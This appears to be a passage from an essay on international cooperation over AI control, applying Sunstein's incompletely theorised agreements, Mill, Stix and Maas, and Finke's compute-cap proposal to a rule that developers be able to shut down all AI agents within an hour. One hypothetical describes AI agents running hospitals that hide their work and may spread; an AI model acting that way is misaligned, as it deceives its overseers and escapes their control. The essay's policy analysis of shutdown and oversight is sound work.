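In an incompletely theorised agreement, the parties agree on a particular rule or action for different reasons. Sunstein's example is the protection of endangered species. Some people think that humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling who is right. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular.

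This is nearly the opposite of a vague text, where the parties agree on the words but not on what they require. The July statement by AI company employees was closer to a vague text, because its signatories disagreed even about what the government should build.

Applied to human control, the method might produce a rule like this:

> A frontier developer must be able to stop every AI agent running on its own computers within one hour, and must prove this in a drill twice a year.

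An American security official could support the rule as protection against a foreign power hijacking the agents. A Chinese official might support it to ensure that companies can carry out the government's orders. A European could want a named person to be responsible, and a researcher who fears superintelligence would value any working off switch. Countries without frontier companies would face no compliance costs. Unlike the minimum and the vague phrase, this rule would change what developers do.

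Sunstein developed the idea mainly for judges, whose position differs from that of governments. Judges have to decide the case in front of them, whereas a government can put off a decision. Judges also have precedents. Sunstein describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on the purpose of punishment, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Governments have no past practice to average when deciding how to control AI systems that nobody has built yet. Sunstein also says that people whose theory does not prevail in court "lose a decision, but not the world". A government that expects AI to determine the balance of power may fear a much greater loss.

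*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to the split between people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the parties need to act before they can resolve their disagreement. For example, both groups might support rules against AI-made disinformation, one to protect today's elections and the other to keep society able to think clearly when more powerful systems arrive. The proposal is sensible, but it concerns scholars who mostly want the same laws and don't have to worry that the other group will use the agreement to gain a military advantage.

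Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out at what point the parties' reasons will lead them to disagree. It can also end a discussion that might have produced a better policy. If the parties settle on a vague principle by mistake, they get what Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds" result, with neither an honest debate nor a usable rule.

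One of their own examples of successful cooperation shows this brittleness. They credit a group of scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002 because its circumstances had changed and it wanted protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states. Russia still wanted the treaty. The treaty lasted 30 years, but an equally brittle agreement on AI might fail sooner, because AI changes much faster than missiles did.

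### Is a shared final goal necessary?

John Stuart Mill thought that people are "more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their first principles, and Sunstein opens his lectures with the passage. Someone who wants governments to cooperate on AI now could build the following argument on it:

1. Some next steps serve several final goals.
2. These steps do not favour one side.
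3. The dispute over final goals will not return when the parties have to make a costly choice.
4. So the parties can cooperate without agreeing on a final goal.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that is fairly easy to separate from making AI more capable, including incident procedures, safety tests and shutdown mechanisms. Countries that want a lead, countries that want parity and people who want a long halt could all use these. But other safety work, such as methods for supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check, might also help a company build stronger systems. Amodei could accept that, but MIRI, which wants to halt the research, could not. The premise is therefore true only of a fairly short list of measures, none of which slows anyone's AI development very much.

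The second premise is more doubtful, because rivals care about who gains more. Suppose a step is worth 1 to one country and 3 to its rival. The first country would gain from it, but will refuse if it minds each unit of its rival's gain more than a third as much as it values a unit of its own. Technical measures can look neutral but still favor one side. A device that reported the location of every advanced chip would help inspectors from any country, but American companies design most of those chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door. Shutdown drills are closer to neutral, since each company would test its own equipment.

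Even with those drills, people would still have to decide when to use the switch. Suppose a company's agents help to run hundreds of hospitals, and an engineer finds that some of them have been hiding their work. Patients may die that night if the company stops all the agents, but the agents may spread if it waits. The official who wanted a named person to be responsible still has to tell that person what to do. The researcher who fears superintelligence would probably stop the agents, while a health minister might wait until morning. They could agree on the rule without comparing their reasons, but now they have to compare them to decide whether to use the switch.

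The same dispute arises over how long a limit should last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied when an agreement that caps training compute should allow the cap to rise. Ideally the cap would rise once AI was safe enough, but to recognise that moment the parties must agree on why they adopted it. Strong safeguards against misuse might satisfy a government that feared engineered pandemics, but would not satisfy one that feared mass unemployment. Leaving the decision to an expert council would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts could weigh the dangers differently from the governments that appointed them.

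Finke proposes postponing the question. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the others would have some time to respond if an outsider tried to catch up.

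This is probably better than pretending the dispute has gone away, but it favors whichever side prefers the default. If a limit expires unless everyone renews it, a government that wants to race can end it by refusing to renew. If the limit continues until everyone agrees to lift it, a government that wants a permanent halt can keep it in place by refusing to agree. The second arrangement is roughly the default under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, when a treaty says nothing about leaving. The renewal clause therefore partly decides the argument about final goals, even if the parties think they have postponed it.

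Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the dangers become clearer, and this did happen with the ozone layer. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and better measurements over the next few years persuaded governments to take stronger action. By contrast, disagreement over the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 grew with time. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this at first, then demanded equality, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. That dispute was about relative strength, which better evidence about battleships would not have resolved. Time may therefore help with the dispute over how dangerous AI is, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with the dispute over whether America should stay ahead.
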